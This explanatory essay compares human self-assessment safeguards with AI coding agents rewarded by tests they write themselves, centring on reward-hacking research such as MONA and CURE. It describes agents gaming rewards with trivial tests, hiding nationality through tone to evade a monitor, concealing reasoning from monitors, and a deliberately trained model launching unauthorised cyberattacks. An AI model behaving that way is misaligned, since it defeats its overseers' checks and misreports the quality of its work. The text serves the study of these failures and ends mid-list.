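# Where comparisons with human self-assessment fail for AI agents

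## People who mark their own work and AI agents that write their own tests

Self-assessment means judging one's own work. Schools and universities use it mostly to help students learn, which educators call formative use. A student compares a draft with a list of criteria, sees what is missing and revises. Self-assessment becomes summative when the judgement counts towards a grade, pay or some other reward, because people then gain by judging their own work generously. An employee who proposes the sales target that will later decide a bonus (a self-set target) similarly gains by setting it low.

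*Grading 600+ students* (Aniche, Mulder and Hermans, 2021) describes a software-testing course at Delft University of Technology in which pairs of first-year students marked their own lab assignments, which made up 20% of the final grade. Each pair also marked the work of another, anonymous pair. Unless a teaching assistant also marked the work, a pair received the higher of the two marks. On average, pairs marked themselves 8–10% higher than their peers did. Overestimation seems to depend on the stakes. *A Critical Review of Research on Student Self-Assessment* (Andrade, 2019) reports an experiment by Tejeiro and colleagues in which overestimation rose sharply once the self-assigned mark counted.

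Some AI systems now work under a similar arrangement. An agent is an AI model that acts over several steps, for example by writing code, running it and reading the error messages. A developer can have a coding agent write tests for a task and then write the program, and reward it according to how many of those tests the program passes. A self-written test is one written by the agent whose work it will be used to judge. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) built this setup at Google DeepMind for *MONA*, as a small model of a future in which agents help to shape the criteria for their own evaluation.

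People have long used audits, second markers, honour pledges and other safeguards to keep summative self-assessment accurate. Whether a safeguard will also work on an AI agent depends on how the agent came to behave as it does, and that differs from the human case in several ways.

### Why anyone allows it

The judge often lacks the time to mark the work. The computer science programme at Delft grew from about 350 students to about 900 in a single year. Aniche and colleagues expected up to 1,350 lab submissions, each taking an hour to mark, at a total cost of more than 30,000 euros. Their 17 assistants each had four to six hours a week, so the marking alone would have taken them more than 13 weeks, in a course with eight or nine weeks of lectures. Dropping the lab work would have deprived students of practice, and the lecturers believed that most students would ignore an ungraded assignment.

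The worker may also know things about the work that the judge cannot easily see. Orvek (2024), in *Ungrading in the Music Theory Classroom*, let students choose their own final course grades, while keeping the right to overrule a choice that a student had plainly not made in good faith. Several students passed who would probably have failed under a points system because of missed classes or missing assignments. Their submitted work and their self-assessments convinced Orvek that they had learned the material. (About some others, who had submitted little and passed themselves anyway, Orvek was much less sure.)

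Both reasons apply to coding agents. Training requires judging a very large number of programs, and the Qwen Team, which develops the Qwen models, describes the trade-off in *The Verification Horizon* (2026). Expert human review captures what the user wanted and is hard to fool, but it "cannot scale". Automated tests scale well but check only a small part of what the user wanted. People usually write these tests. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes the common method, which is to take a bug and its fix from a public software project and collect tests that fail before the fix and pass after it. The agent gets the version with the bug and never sees the tests.

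Good tests of this kind are scarce. *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that even carefully curated collections typically have three to five tests per question, too few to distinguish a correct program from one that passes by luck. *ZeroCoder* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites the cost of human-made tests as the reason for having one model write both the programs and the tests. Inside knowledge also helps, because a tester that can read the program can target its weak points. *Code-A1* notes that a tester that sees only the task description tends to write generic tests that miss the program's particular bugs.

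### How reinforcement learning changes an agent

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts at tasks, such as "write a function that adds up the even numbers in a list". Each complete attempt is called a rollout. The model's policy is its rule for choosing outputs, and it is stored in the model's weights, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts. Because the policy assigns probabilities to outputs, the same task can produce many different attempts. A grader, which may be a set of tests or a second model acting as judge, gives each attempt a numerical score called the reward. The training program then uses a policy gradient to adjust the weights so that better-rewarded attempts become more likely, and moves on to the next task.

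The version that Wang and colleagues use compares attempts at the same task with one another. Each attempt gets a score called its advantage:

advantage = (its reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Training then raises the probability of attempts with a positive advantage and lowers that of the rest, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Suppose two of the model's eight attempts pass all their tests (reward 1) and six fail (reward 0). The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing attempt about −0.58. If all eight had passed, every advantage would be zero and the weights would hardly change, which is one reason Fan and colleagues discard overly easy tasks before training begins.

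If one of the two successful programs is correct and the other passed only because its tests were empty, both still have an advantage of +1.73. The formula includes the reward but not how the attempt earned it. *Coding or Cheating?* points out that training therefore strengthens whatever satisfied the grader, just as it would strengthen a real solution.

The weights would shift towards empty tests even if the model did not know that a reward exists. A model may come to choose actions because of what it believes the grader rewards, which is called reward-seeking, but the shift does not require such a belief.

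### Reward hacking and honest mistakes

Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way the designer would not want. *Countdown-Code* (2026) defines it so that a program can check for it. Its arithmetic puzzles have a proxy reward, which is used for training, and a true reward, which is hidden from the model during training. An attempt is a hack when the proxy reward is 1 and the true reward is 0. Outside such puzzles nobody has the true reward, and the usual substitute is a held-out test that the agent neither wrote nor saw.

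The definition is broad enough to cover the honest mistakes any programmer makes as well as cheating. With the function that adds up even numbers, for example, the agent might write a test that expects 7 for the list 2, 3, 4, when the right answer is 6. Or it might write ten sensible tests but forget to test negative numbers, and so miss a fault in how the program handles them.

A third possibility is ten lists that contain no even numbers. The right answer is then always 0, so a program that always returns 0 passes. Each test is correct, so a reviewer who checks them one by one will find nothing wrong, but as a set they are worthless. The agents of Farquhar and colleagues drifted towards tests of roughly this kind. The extreme case is a test that passes whatever the program does, such as the Python line "assert True". Fan and colleagues had to discourage this with a separate reward for tests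 that catch deliberately broken programs. Nunez (2026), in *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests*, calls the general slide towards trivial tests "permissiveness collapse". In the coding setup of *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), an empty test function could earn the same maximum reward as a correct solution.

The Qwen Team distinguishes false passes that arise passively, from gaps in the tests, from those that arise because the agent actively exploits something. This distinction is harder to make with self-written tests, because the agent also creates the gaps. A single easy test proves very little, but the pattern over many attempts is revealing. Accidental errors go in both directions, so a test with the wrong expected answer will sometimes fail a good program and reduce the agent's reward. If the agent writes easy tests because they earn more reward, almost all the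 errors will be in its favour, and such tests will become more common as training goes on.

An agent may well write its first easy test by accident, and training then makes this a habit. So "chosen because it is easy" can mean either that the model reasoned its way to the easy test or that training selected for easy tests without such reasoning. Students who inflate their marks fit the first sense better, though people also pick up habits from reward.

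Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites a finding by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of one coding test. The evidence on whether more capable models do this more often is mixed. Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) of Anthropic write in *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker* that the industry has no general solution to reward hacking.

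### Four claimed differences

Four proposed differences between people and agents could make a safeguard used for people fail when applied to agents. Each may hold for all agents, only some, or none.

**The agent has no reputation or career to protect.** An employee may work carefully this year because others will judge their ability by the results and pay them accordingly later. Economists call this motive career concerns. A student will meet the same lecturer again and may want a reference. An agent earns no salary and often remembers nothing from one task to the next. But developers keep records of how their models behave and use them to decide whether to retrain or withdraw a model, so an agent might have something like a career without caring about it.

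**Training pushes directly towards passing.** A grade affects a student's conduct through the student's own choices, and a student can see that an inflated mark would benefit them and still decline to give it. The policy gradient directly changes the model that will produce the next attempt. If that fully explains the agent's behaviour, a safeguard that relies on persuasion has nobody to persuade. The explanation may be incomplete, since some models do reason about the grader before they act.

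**The agent gets almost unlimited attempts.** The Delft students marked their own graded work three times in a term. Training can repeat the same kind of task so often that an agent will find a loophole that turns up only once in a thousand tries. Yet people with unlimited attempts can behave in much the same way. Orvek recalls a college computer course with online quizzes that students could retake as often as they liked. The questions stayed the same and wrong answers were marked, so students could get a perfect score after a few tries by changing only those answers. Orvek memorised the answers for the exams, earned an A and "learned pretty much nothing". This difference may therefore come more from the number of attempts allowed than from the agent being an AI.

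**The agent has no internalised norms.** An internalised norm is a standard that someone keeps even when breaking it would benefit them and nobody would notice. The Delft lecturers relied on such a norm when they reminded students of their academic honour agreement. Developers also train models to follow rules of conduct, and the models often do. This is weak evidence that they have internalised the rules, because the test is whether they still follow them when cheating would help and go unnoticed.

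### The order of the checks

The four claims matter only where a safeguard relies on the thing in dispute, so each safeguard needs its own analysis. The first step is to identify what the safeguard depends on, which is often something nobody mentions because all people have it. The next is to check whether the agent in question has it too. The last is to decide whether to keep, change or replace the safeguard.

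Two of the Delft arrangements show why the second step is worthwhile. The honour agreement depends on students who already hold a norm of honesty or at least fear the consequences of breaking it. Applying it to an agent would require evidence on the fourth claim and possibly the first. In the other arrangement, teaching assistants re-marked assignments where the self-mark and the peer mark were far apart. That safeguard depends on a competent marker whom the student cannot influence, not on the student's conscience. For a coding agent, a held-out test might fill that role even if the agent has no norms.

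The comparison can also fail in the other direction, because developers can do things to agents that employers cannot do to staff. Qi and colleagues deliberately trained a large model in 80 environments they knew were open to cheating, then compared it with the version they had started from. (An environment supplies the tasks and the grader that scores them.) In simulated security exercises, the trained model launched unauthorised cyberattacks, and the starting version never did. An employer who suspects that a bonus scheme has corrupted a clerk cannot run the same test, because it requires a copy of the clerk from before the scheme.

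Developers can also start two agents from the same model and give them opposed rewards. Wang and colleagues did this with a program-writer and a test-writer, rewarding the test-writer for exposing faults. Developers can also monitor agents more closely than most employees would accept. The Qwen Team records each command, file inspection and network access behind a program. When it monitored those records and filtered out badly designed tasks, the share of tasks that its agents resolved by hacking fell from 28.57% to 0.56% across three sets of coding problems.

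These extra powers can fail in their own ways. Rogero warns that when developers reward a model based on a monitor's assessment of its written reasoning, the model can learn to hide its reasoning and keep cheating. A monitor that is part of the reward is therefore a different safeguard from one that isn't, and each needs its own check.

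## Find out what each human safeguard depends on

People overrate their own work either because they miss its faults or because they see the faults and give themselves a good mark anyway. Clearer criteria may help someone who misses faults, but they will do little about someone who hides them. A penalty may discourage people from hiding faults, but it will do little to help them notice faults they have missed. Knowing how much of the human error comes from poor judgement and how much from dishonesty therefore helps show what a safeguard depends on.

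### How well students judge their own work

*Student self-assessment* (Nieminen and Boud, 2025) traces the practice of comparing students' own marks with their teachers' back to 1932. Such studies usually report a correlation, which shows how closely the two sets of marks rise and fall together, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. It does not show how generous the marks are. If every student in a class gave themselves two points more than the teacher did, the correlation would still be 1. Many studies therefore also report the average gap between the two sets of marks.

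People's self-assessments correlate moderately with other assessments of their performance. Falchikov and Boud (1989), in *Student self-assessment in higher education*, pooled earlier studies and found closer agreement in advanced courses than in introductory ones, and in science than in other subjects. Panadero, Brown and Strijbos (2015), in *The Future of Student Self-Assessment*, give that review's correlations as 0.39 overall and 0.69 for advanced courses. Later reviews report similar overall correlations. *A meta-analysis of self-assessment and language performance in language testing and assessment* covers 67 studies with more than 68,500 participants and reports a correlation of 0.466 between people's ratings of their own language ability and their measured performance. *How Accurate Are Our Students?* (2023), which draws on 160 articles and 29,352 participants, reports a figure equivalent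 to about 0.44. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one set of marks that the other accounts for, so a correlation of 0.466 leaves almost four-fifths unexplained.

Some of the disagreement may come from the teacher's grading. Andrade points out in *A Critical Review of Research on Student Self-Assessment* that teachers' grades are unreliable, and so prefers to call agreement with them "consistency" rather than "accuracy".

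*How Accurate Are Our Students?* found that students overrate their own work on average, but only by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Weaker students tend to overrate their work and stronger students to underrate it, so the errors partly cancel out in the average. In *Beyond the Accuracy Gap in Self-assessment* (Pinedo, Panadero and colleagues, 2025), 112 psychology students in Madrid scored their own essays without a marking guide. Their scores were only weakly related to the instructor's, and most students scored themselves slightly too low. In interviews afterwards, strong students attributed their underrating to a pessimistic view of themselves, while weak students who had overrated their essays mentioned optimism and overconfidence.

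According to Panadero and colleagues, beginners lack the knowledge they would need both to do the work well and to notice when they have done it badly. So a beginner can overrate their own essay in good faith, and threatening punishment won't fix that. Experience, feedback and concrete criteria help, whereas students who go by how hard they worked judge themselves less accurately.

Criteria do not always stop people from rating their own work too generously, though. *Validation of rubric‐based evaluation for bachelor's theses* describes a food science degree that had introduced a rubric, a table setting out what work at each level looks like. The students still gave their own theses 9.08 on average, while the committee of teachers gave them 7.87.

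### When the self-mark counts

In the 1970s, some educators hoped that the marks students gave their own work could replace teachers' marks. Nieminen and Boud write that the idea failed because students' marks did not seem accurate enough and, more importantly, because a mark that counts gives students a reason to misreport even when they can judge their work well.

Tejeiro, Gómez-Vallecillo and colleagues (2012), in *Summative self-assessment in higher education*, tried to measure the effect of that incentive at the University of Cádiz. The participants were first-year students training to teach young children, in two classes with the same professor and teaching methods. In a class of 62 taking educational psychology, the professor alone decided the final mark. In a class of 60 taking a course on tutoring and families, the student's self-assigned mark counted for 5% of the total. Just before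 the written exam, both classes rated how well they had learned each part of the course and gave themselves a final mark out of 10. The professor graded everything else before looking at the self-marks.

Students marked themselves less accurately when the self-mark counted, although the researchers had expected them to take more care and so be more accurate. The correlation between the student's mark and the professor's was 0.331 when the self-mark did not count and 0.099, statistically indistinguishable from zero, when it did. The gap between the two marks ranged from −1.1 to +2.3 points when the self-mark did not count, and from −2.4 to +4.1 points when it did. The professor interviewed the ten students with the largest gaps, all of whom came from the class where the mark counted. Some who had marked themselves too high said they wanted the best mark they could get, and others had found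 it hard to judge or could not explain their mark. Among those who had marked themselves too low, some had felt stressed and some had not wanted to look selfish.

Errors therefore grew in both directions, not only upwards as Andrade's summary suggests. The average self-mark was 0.28 points above the professor's mark when self-marks counted and 0.11 above when they did not. Neither gap was statistically significant.

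The study is also weaker evidence than its frequent use as a warning suggests. The researchers did not assign students to the two conditions at random, so the difference may have come from the courses or the classes. With groups this small, chance alone would produce a difference between the two correlations at least this large about one time in five. (The paper also prints a correlation of .270 between self-marks and exam marks in the class where self-marks counted. The p-value beside it, .838, fits a correlation of .027, so a digit has probably slipped.)

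The students showed restraint, though any of them could simply have written down a 10. They gave themselves 7.72 on average, against the professor's 7.44, so they took only about 11% of the extra marks available to them. Each extra point added just 0.05 to a final mark out of 10, and some students may have thought that too little to risk looking greedy in front of a professor who knew them.

Andrade explains the mixed record of self-assessment by its purpose. When students judge a draft to improve it, their judgements tend to agree fairly well with those of teachers and other experts. According to Andrade, students inflate the marks they give themselves when those marks count, and this seems too obvious to need more research.

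*How Accurate Are Our Students?* complicates that explanation, because overestimation there was smaller when the assessment was not formative. The two findings may be compatible, because "not formative" covers more than marks that count towards a grade. For example, a volunteer who guesses an exam score for a psychologist is not using the guess to learn and gains nothing by inflating it. According to the review, its studies also differed greatly and often left out important details of their methods. So the advice never to let self-marks count is based on a sensible argument about incentives and rather weak evidence of their effect.

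There is some evidence that good criteria help even when marks count. Panadero and colleagues cite an experiment in which university students assessed work that counted toward their final grade. Students with a rubric assessed themselves more accurately than those without one.

### Ratings and budgets at work

Employees and supervisors agree about the employees' performance even less than students and teachers agree about the students'. *Self-other agreement in job performance ratings* (Heidemeier and Moser, 2009) combined 115 correlations covering 37,752 people. The average correlation between self-ratings and supervisors' ratings was 0.22, or 0.34 after a statistical correction. In Western samples, employees rated themselves about a third of a standard deviation higher than their supervisors did. Agreement depended mainly on the kind of job and on whether the ratings used indicators that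 need no judgement.

The generous self-ratings may reflect self-interest, since a good rating can help with pay and promotion. But an employee also knows about effort and obstacles that a supervisor never sees, and may honestly give them more weight. The ratings alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

A department head who expects to spend 90,000 euros may ask for 100,000 to make the budget easy to meet. Accountants call the extra 10,000 budget slack. *Honesty in Managerial Reporting* (Evans, Hannan, Krishnan and Moser, 2001) describes an experiment in which participants played managers reporting costs to a firm. They knew the exact cost, so any slack was deliberate. Participants often gave up money to report honestly or partly honestly, and in general they did not lie more when lying paid more. They were less honest under a contract that left managers a smaller share of the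 surplus. A firm that assumes all its managers will pad their budgets would therefore misjudge many of them, and may encourage padding if its contracts seem unfair.

### Lying when nobody can find out

The budget result fits a much larger body of experiments, most of which use a version of a design that Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi published in 2013. A participant rolls a die in private, reports the number and receives more money for a higher number. No individual can be caught lying, but researchers can measure lying in a group because a fair die shows each number about one time in six. If 200 out of 600 people report the best-paid number, roughly 100 of them have lied, because only about 100 should have rolled it.

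Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2016), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, combined 90 studies of this kind, with 44,390 participants in 47 countries. Just over half the participants were students, and the rest included children, bankers and nuns. To compare dice with coins and urns, the researchers put every payment on one scale. For payments at or above the honest average, the formula is:

standardised report = (payment − average honest payment) ÷ (highest payment − average honest payment)

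A group scores 0 if it earns what honest people would earn, and 1 if everybody claims the maximum. In an experiment that pays between nothing and one dollar, honest people would earn 50 cents on average, and people who always claimed the maximum would earn a dollar. The average score was 0.234, which corresponds to about 62 cents, so participants gave up roughly three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying.

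This figure is a group average, so it does not mean that three-quarters of people are honest. The same average could come from a few people who lie as much as possible or from many who lie a little. Some people clearly do lie a little. In almost every experiment with a six-sided die, participants reported the second-best number more often than expected by chance, although anyone willing to lie could have claimed the best one.

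Higher stakes barely changed the result. The maximum gain ranged from a few cents to 50 dollars, and each extra dollar raised or lowered the score by less than 0.01. In some experiments participants reported up to 50 times, and repetition was associated with slightly more honest reports. Participants also behaved very similarly in the dozen or so studies where the money came from another participant rather than the experimenter.

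Abeler and colleagues then ran new experiments, with more than 1,600 people, to find out why participants hold back. In one experiment, people drew from an urn and reported whether they had drawn the better-paid result. When the share of better-paid results in the urn rose from 10% to 60%, the share of people who lied rose by almost 30 percentage points. A dislike of lying as such would not explain this increase, because the lie is the same whatever the urn contains. But the urn's contents do affect how suspicious a claim looks. Suppose 30% of those who draw the lower-paid result lie about it. With 10% better-paid results in the urn, 73% of the people who claim one are lying. With 60%, only 17% are.

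In another experiment a computer made the draw, so the researchers could later see what each person had really drawn. People exaggerated less, even though the procedure kept their identities hidden to reassure them that a lie would not cost them anything later. Changing what participants believed about other people's honesty, by more than 20 percentage points, had no clear effect. Of the many explanations that the researchers considered, only two survived all the tests, and both combine a wish to be honest with a wish to look honest. In a simple version, people weigh up a report like this:

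value of a report = payment − cost of lying, if the report is false − weight × probability that someone who gives this report has lied

The cost of lying corresponds to an internalised norm, because the person bears it even if nobody will ever know. The last term, which concerns appearances, resembles concern for a reputation but does not require a career, a future employer or even a second meeting.

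Unlike a die roll, most self-assessment leaves room for argument. Someone who rolled a two and reports a five knows the report is false, but a student who gives a mediocre essay a good mark can half believe the essay deserves it. *The truth about lies* (Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, 2019), a meta-analysis of 565 experiments, compares four kinds of cheating experiment. One of them, the matrix task, is closer to marking one's own work. Participants try some number puzzles, receive the answers, report how many they solved and destroy the answer sheet. How much people cheated varied with the set-up. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Meta-Analysis on the Psychology of Lying*, Hertwig concludes that dishonesty depends on both the person and the situation. The die-roll results are therefore good evidence that many people have a norm against lying, but a poor guide to how much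 a particular class or office will inflate its marks.

People may credit safeguards for good behavior that the safeguards did not cause. A school that introduces spot checks and finds little cheating may conclude that the checks work, even though most of its pupils would have behaved reasonably well without them.

### What holds each safeguard up

**Reputation** works partly through career concerns, which economists have modelled formally. The die-roll experiments show that people also care how they look to strangers who can do nothing for them. Both motives depend on someone being able to connect the judgement with the person who made it.

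**Sanctions** depend on fear of loss and on detection, which requires evidence that the worker has not been able to change. They can also backfire. O'Neill and Morcke (2016), in *Summative peer marking?*, discuss an experiment by Steverding and colleagues in which students marked one another's work. Some risked a lower grade of their own if their marks were inconsistent with those of two experienced examiners. The penalty was meant to prevent friendly marking, but those students marked more generously than the students who faced no penalty. One possible reason is that they did not know how strict the examiners would be, and a penalty cannot help much if people don't know the standard they are judged against.

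**Honour pledges** rely on a norm, but many honour codes also threaten punishment. When a pledge seems to work, it may therefore be hard to tell whether people acted from conscience or fear. The Delft students had an academic honour agreement, but they also knew a teaching assistant might re-mark their work.

**A random audit** corrects only the cases that somebody checks. For all the others it relies on fear. Someone who cares only about money will cheat unless

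chance of an audit × penalty > chance of no audit × gain from cheating

If an audit has a one-in-ten chance of happening, the penalty for cheating has to be more than nine times the gain to deter a worker who weighs the odds. Real audits often work with smaller penalties, presumably because most people are not that calculating. The auditor also needs records that the worker cannot rewrite, and the worker must not know in advance which cases the auditor will pick.

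**A second marker** can check work without relying on the worker's conscience, but has to see the work itself rather than the worker's account of it, and the second mark has to be able to change the result. At Delft the higher mark normally counted, so a stricter peer changed nothing unless the gap between the marks was wide enough to bring in a teaching assistant. Second markers also have motives, and a friend may be generous, which is a good reason to keep the markers anonymous.

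**Separation of duties** means that nobody controls both the work and the check on it. For example, a clerk who approves payments does not also keep the accounts. This keeps the worker from changing the record, but two people can still agree to cheat. A norm against this, or the fear that one will report the other, usually stops them.

**Limited resits** depend on attempts being scarce. In the computer course that Orvek took, unlimited attempts at the same quiz let students find the answers by elimination. The die-roll participants who reported 50 times did not become less honest, but how to cheat was obvious from the start, so they had nothing to learn from repetition. A limit matters most when each failure reveals something about how to pass. Changing the questions each time gives some of the same protection.

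**Published criteria** mainly help people who want to judge fairly but don't know how. Someone who wants a high mark can ignore the criteria or interpret them generously. The criteria also make it easier for another person to challenge an inflated mark, but that protection depends on the other person examining the work independently.

Most of these safeguards depend on more than one condition, and losing any one condition can make the safeguard fail.

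| Safeguard | What it depends on | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Fear of later loss; a wish to look honest | Nobody can link the judgement to the worker, or the worker does not care |
| Sanctions | Fear of later loss; information the worker cannot alter | The penalty does not hurt, or the worker controls the evidence |
| Honour pledge | A norm; often fear of later loss as well | The worker never held the norm and expects no punishment |
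| Random audit | Information the worker cannot alter; fear of later loss in unaudited cases | The worker can edit the records, predict the audit or shrug off the penalty |
| Second marker | Information the worker cannot alter; a norm or fear that keeps the marker honest | The marker relies on the worker's account, favours the worker or has no say in the result |
| Separation of duties | Information the worker cannot alter; a norm or fear that prevents collusion | The worker gains access to the check, or the two sides cooperate |
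| Limited resits | Scarce attempts | The worker can practise on the same questions elsewhere |
| Published criteria | A norm of applying them fairly; information the worker cannot alter, if someone else checks | The worker wants a high mark and nobody else looks at the work |

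## Look at how agents behave when their own tests decide the reward

Most people who can inflate their own results take only part of what they could get, as the students in Tejeiro and colleagues' study did. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues reported on an AI agent in a comparable position, where most of its reward depended on tests it had written itself.

### The test-driven development experiment

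The agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small language model that Google released in 2024. Its tasks were short Python problems, such as deciding whether a triangle is isosceles from the lengths of its sides. The researchers started with a public collection of beginners' problems. Many had wrong tests, or wording that even expert programmers could not interpret, so the researchers used a larger Gemini model to rewrite them and add new ones. They then generated 20 solutions to each problem and kept only the problems where one kind of answer clearly dominated, since a wide spread suggests unclear wording. This left 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, each with 10 to 20 held-out tests.

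In each attempt, the agent first read the problem and wrote ten tests, each giving an input and the output a correct program should produce. It then reread the problem along with its own tests and wrote the program.

A separate copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash, which training did not change, scored the tests. It checked whether each input was valid for the problem and whether the expected output was right. A test earned 1 point for meeting both conditions, 0.3 for meeting one and nothing for meeting neither, and the agent's score was the average. The agent also earned a small reward for writing the right number of tests. The score did not measure coverage, which is how much of the problem the tests examine as a group. The researchers left this out to imitate a situation where an overseer can judge only part of the work and relies on the agent for the rest.

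The reward for the program was the share of the agent's own tests that it passed, minus 0.002 per character of code. Rewards for the tests counted a tenth as much.

The researchers trained ten agents in the ordinary way and ten with MONA, the method they were trying out. The runs differed in their random seed, a number that sets the order of the tasks and the randomness in the agent's outputs. The researchers then used the held-out tests to measure the quality of the programs.

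### How the tests became trivial

At the start of training, the agent's tests were mostly correct but rather narrow, and its programs contained obvious mistakes. For instance, when the problem asked for the smaller of two numbers, the agent wrote a program that returned the larger one.

After 300 to 400 training steps, both kinds of agent were writing better programs, but their tests had begun to differ. In one problem, the agents had to write a program that capitalises the first and last letter of every word in a string. The ordinary agent tested it on single words, such as "python" and "bigdata", and on an empty string. The MONA agent also tested whole sentences, single letters and a string containing only a space. A program that treats a sentence as one long word would pass tests like the ordinary agent's but fail on the sentences.

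By about step 500, the ordinary agent's tests had become worthless. For a problem about sorting a list of numbers, it wrote the same test ten times, checking that the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 came out unchanged. Its program returned whatever list it received, which passed because the test list was already in order. The MONA agent solved the problem correctly using only Python's built-in sorting function. The ordinary agent's program was eight characters shorter, which reduced its length penalty by 0.016, and the researchers think this penalty probably strengthened the habit. Later in training, the ordinary agent settled on a trick that works for almost any problem. It repeated one test ten times and wrote a program that always returned the answer to that test.

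The ordinary agents' measured reward rose high while their score on the held-out tests stayed low. The MONA agents earned less measured reward but wrote much better programs. A developer choosing by training reward alone would have picked the worse agents.

Each of the ten copies was a correct test and earned full marks, so checking each test more strictly would not have helped. Easy tests also earned the agent as much as thorough ones in the first step and made the second step easier.

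The prompts told the agent to output only code and no reasoning, so it never wrote down a plan to make the tests easy, but it developed the habit of writing easy tests anyway. This fits the earlier point that training can select for easy tests whether or not the model thinks about the reward, although the model could have had a plan without writing it down.

### Separating the tests from the later reward

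Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each step with its own reward and with the rewards that come after it. In symbols, it looks for the action at step i that maximises

r(i) + E[γ × r(i+1) + γ² × r(i+2) + …]

Here r(i) is the reward for step i, E means the expected value, and γ (gamma) is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. Counting later rewards usually helps, because it lets an agent learn to prepare for later steps. In this experiment, it also led the agent to give itself easy tests.

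MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It looks for the action that maximises

r_I(i) + r_A(i)

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is approval, an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be for the rest of the task. Rewards from later steps no longer appear. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways the overseer could recognise as useful at the time.

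Suppose thorough tests and easy tests both get full marks for correctness, worth 0.1 after weighting. The agent's program passes 60% of the thorough tests and all of the easy ones. If we ignore the length penalty and set γ to 1, ordinary training credits the thorough tests with 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 and the easy tests with 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.1, so the agent comes to write easy tests more often. MONA credits both with 0.1, so the agent has no reason to prefer either.

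In the experiment, the score for valid and correct tests served as the overseer's approval. Both groups of agents received the same rewards and differed only in whether the program's reward also counted towards the choice of tests. MONA therefore did not need to recognise or penalise easy tests. Farquhar and colleagues report that the MONA agents did try writing easy tests during training, but that training did not reinforce this.

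It would be hard to do the same with a person. A lecturer who set an exam and then sat it would know that the mark was coming, even if a colleague judged the questions beforehand without regard to that mark. Developers can decide which rewards affect each of an agent's steps, but this removes only the incentive that training creates. The researchers warn that a model with a lasting aim of its own might still prepare a trick for later, and MONA offers no guarantee against that.

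### When the overseer judges by results

A second task, about loan applications, revealed a condition that MONA depends on. In the first step, the agent summarised a made-up application, leaving out the applicant's nationality. In the second, it read only that summary and accepted or rejected the application. A monitor penalised summaries that mentioned or hinted at nationality. The researchers had rigged the data so that an applicant's finances pointed to the right decision 70% of the time and nationality always did. A right decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

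Ordinary agents exceeded that limit and hardly ever triggered the monitor. They had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. In this invented data, the right decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. One applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The agent wrote that she had a very low debt-to-income ratio when the application listed her as Welsh, but that the same figures left very little disposable income when it listed her as English. The MONA agents scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality in the application made little difference to their decisions.

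The researchers then replaced the overseer's judgement of each summary with the score for a loan decision based on it. A frozen model, which training did not change, read the summary and made the decision. Hacking returned, as the agent again learned to slant its summaries and the frozen model responded to the slant. Training still optimised each step only for its own reward, but that reward now included the outcome.

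For self-written tests, this means an overseer must approve them based on whether they look sensible before anyone runs the program, not on how well the resulting program scored. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to make this judgement, roughly from safest to least safe. In the safest, the overseer asks whether the step would help if the overseer had to finish the task. In the least safe, the overseer waits for the real final reward, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. Even an expert forecast can reward the trick, because traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality and correctly forecast a high score.

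Good foresight is also difficult to automate. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) studied this in the third MONA task, a small grid puzzle in which the agent should push one box into a hole but can score twice by first blocking a camera with another box. In the original study, the agent was more likely to learn this trick when training looked further ahead. In that study's data, ordinary training produced the trick 91.5% of the time, while MONA with a perfect overseer never produced it and led to the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time. When Heath used a learned model as the overseer, the best version also produced no hacking, but the agent did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. The agent may have needed more training, since these runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, against about a million in the original study. The absence of hacking is not very reassuring either, because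 an agent that seldom manages the task has not shown that it would avoid the trick once it was capable of it.

### Limits of the experiment

In the programming task, the researchers told the agent in its prompt that it was "a bad programmer" and should write an incorrect solution. They did this because Gemini 1.5 Flash had already practiced so much on similar problems that it would have learned little from training. The prompt alone doesn't explain why ordinary agents wrote worthless tests, because the MONA agents had the same prompt and wrote good ones. The researchers also report that ordinary agents learn the trick without it. The comparison between the two methods is therefore still valid, but how fast the tests became trivial is weak evidence about other models. The researchers believe that the prompt affected what the agent tried "in subtle ways".

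Attempts in the programming experiment were also only two steps long, while a coding agent at work may take hundreds. The grid puzzle was the only longer task. Google also kept some details of its training procedure private, so nobody outside the company can repeat the programming experiment exactly.

MONA does not stop cheating that takes a single step. In the second step the agent can see its ten tests, so it can write a program that recognises the ten inputs and returns the ten expected outputs. That program would be useless even if the tests were excellent. Farquhar and colleagues argue that cheating within one step is usually easier to detect, but they call this a pragmatic argument. They also expect MONA to reduce performance somewhat, because an agent cannot learn good strategies that its overseer does not recognise as good in advance. For the systems of early 2025 they recommended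 better monitoring instead.

### Why CURE's tests improved

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a single model to write both programs and tests, and it got better at both. In their method, CURE, the model writes 16 programs and 16 tests for each problem. CURE then runs every program against all 16 tests and against the tests that came with the problem, known as ground-truth tests.

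The reward for a program is the number of ground-truth tests it passes. The model's own tests have no effect on it, so the model cannot raise this reward by writing easy tests. The ground-truth tests also sort the 16 programs into correct ones, which pass them all, and wrong ones. The reward for a self-written test then depends on how well it separates the two groups:

- If every correct program passes the test, its reward is the number of wrong programs that fail it.
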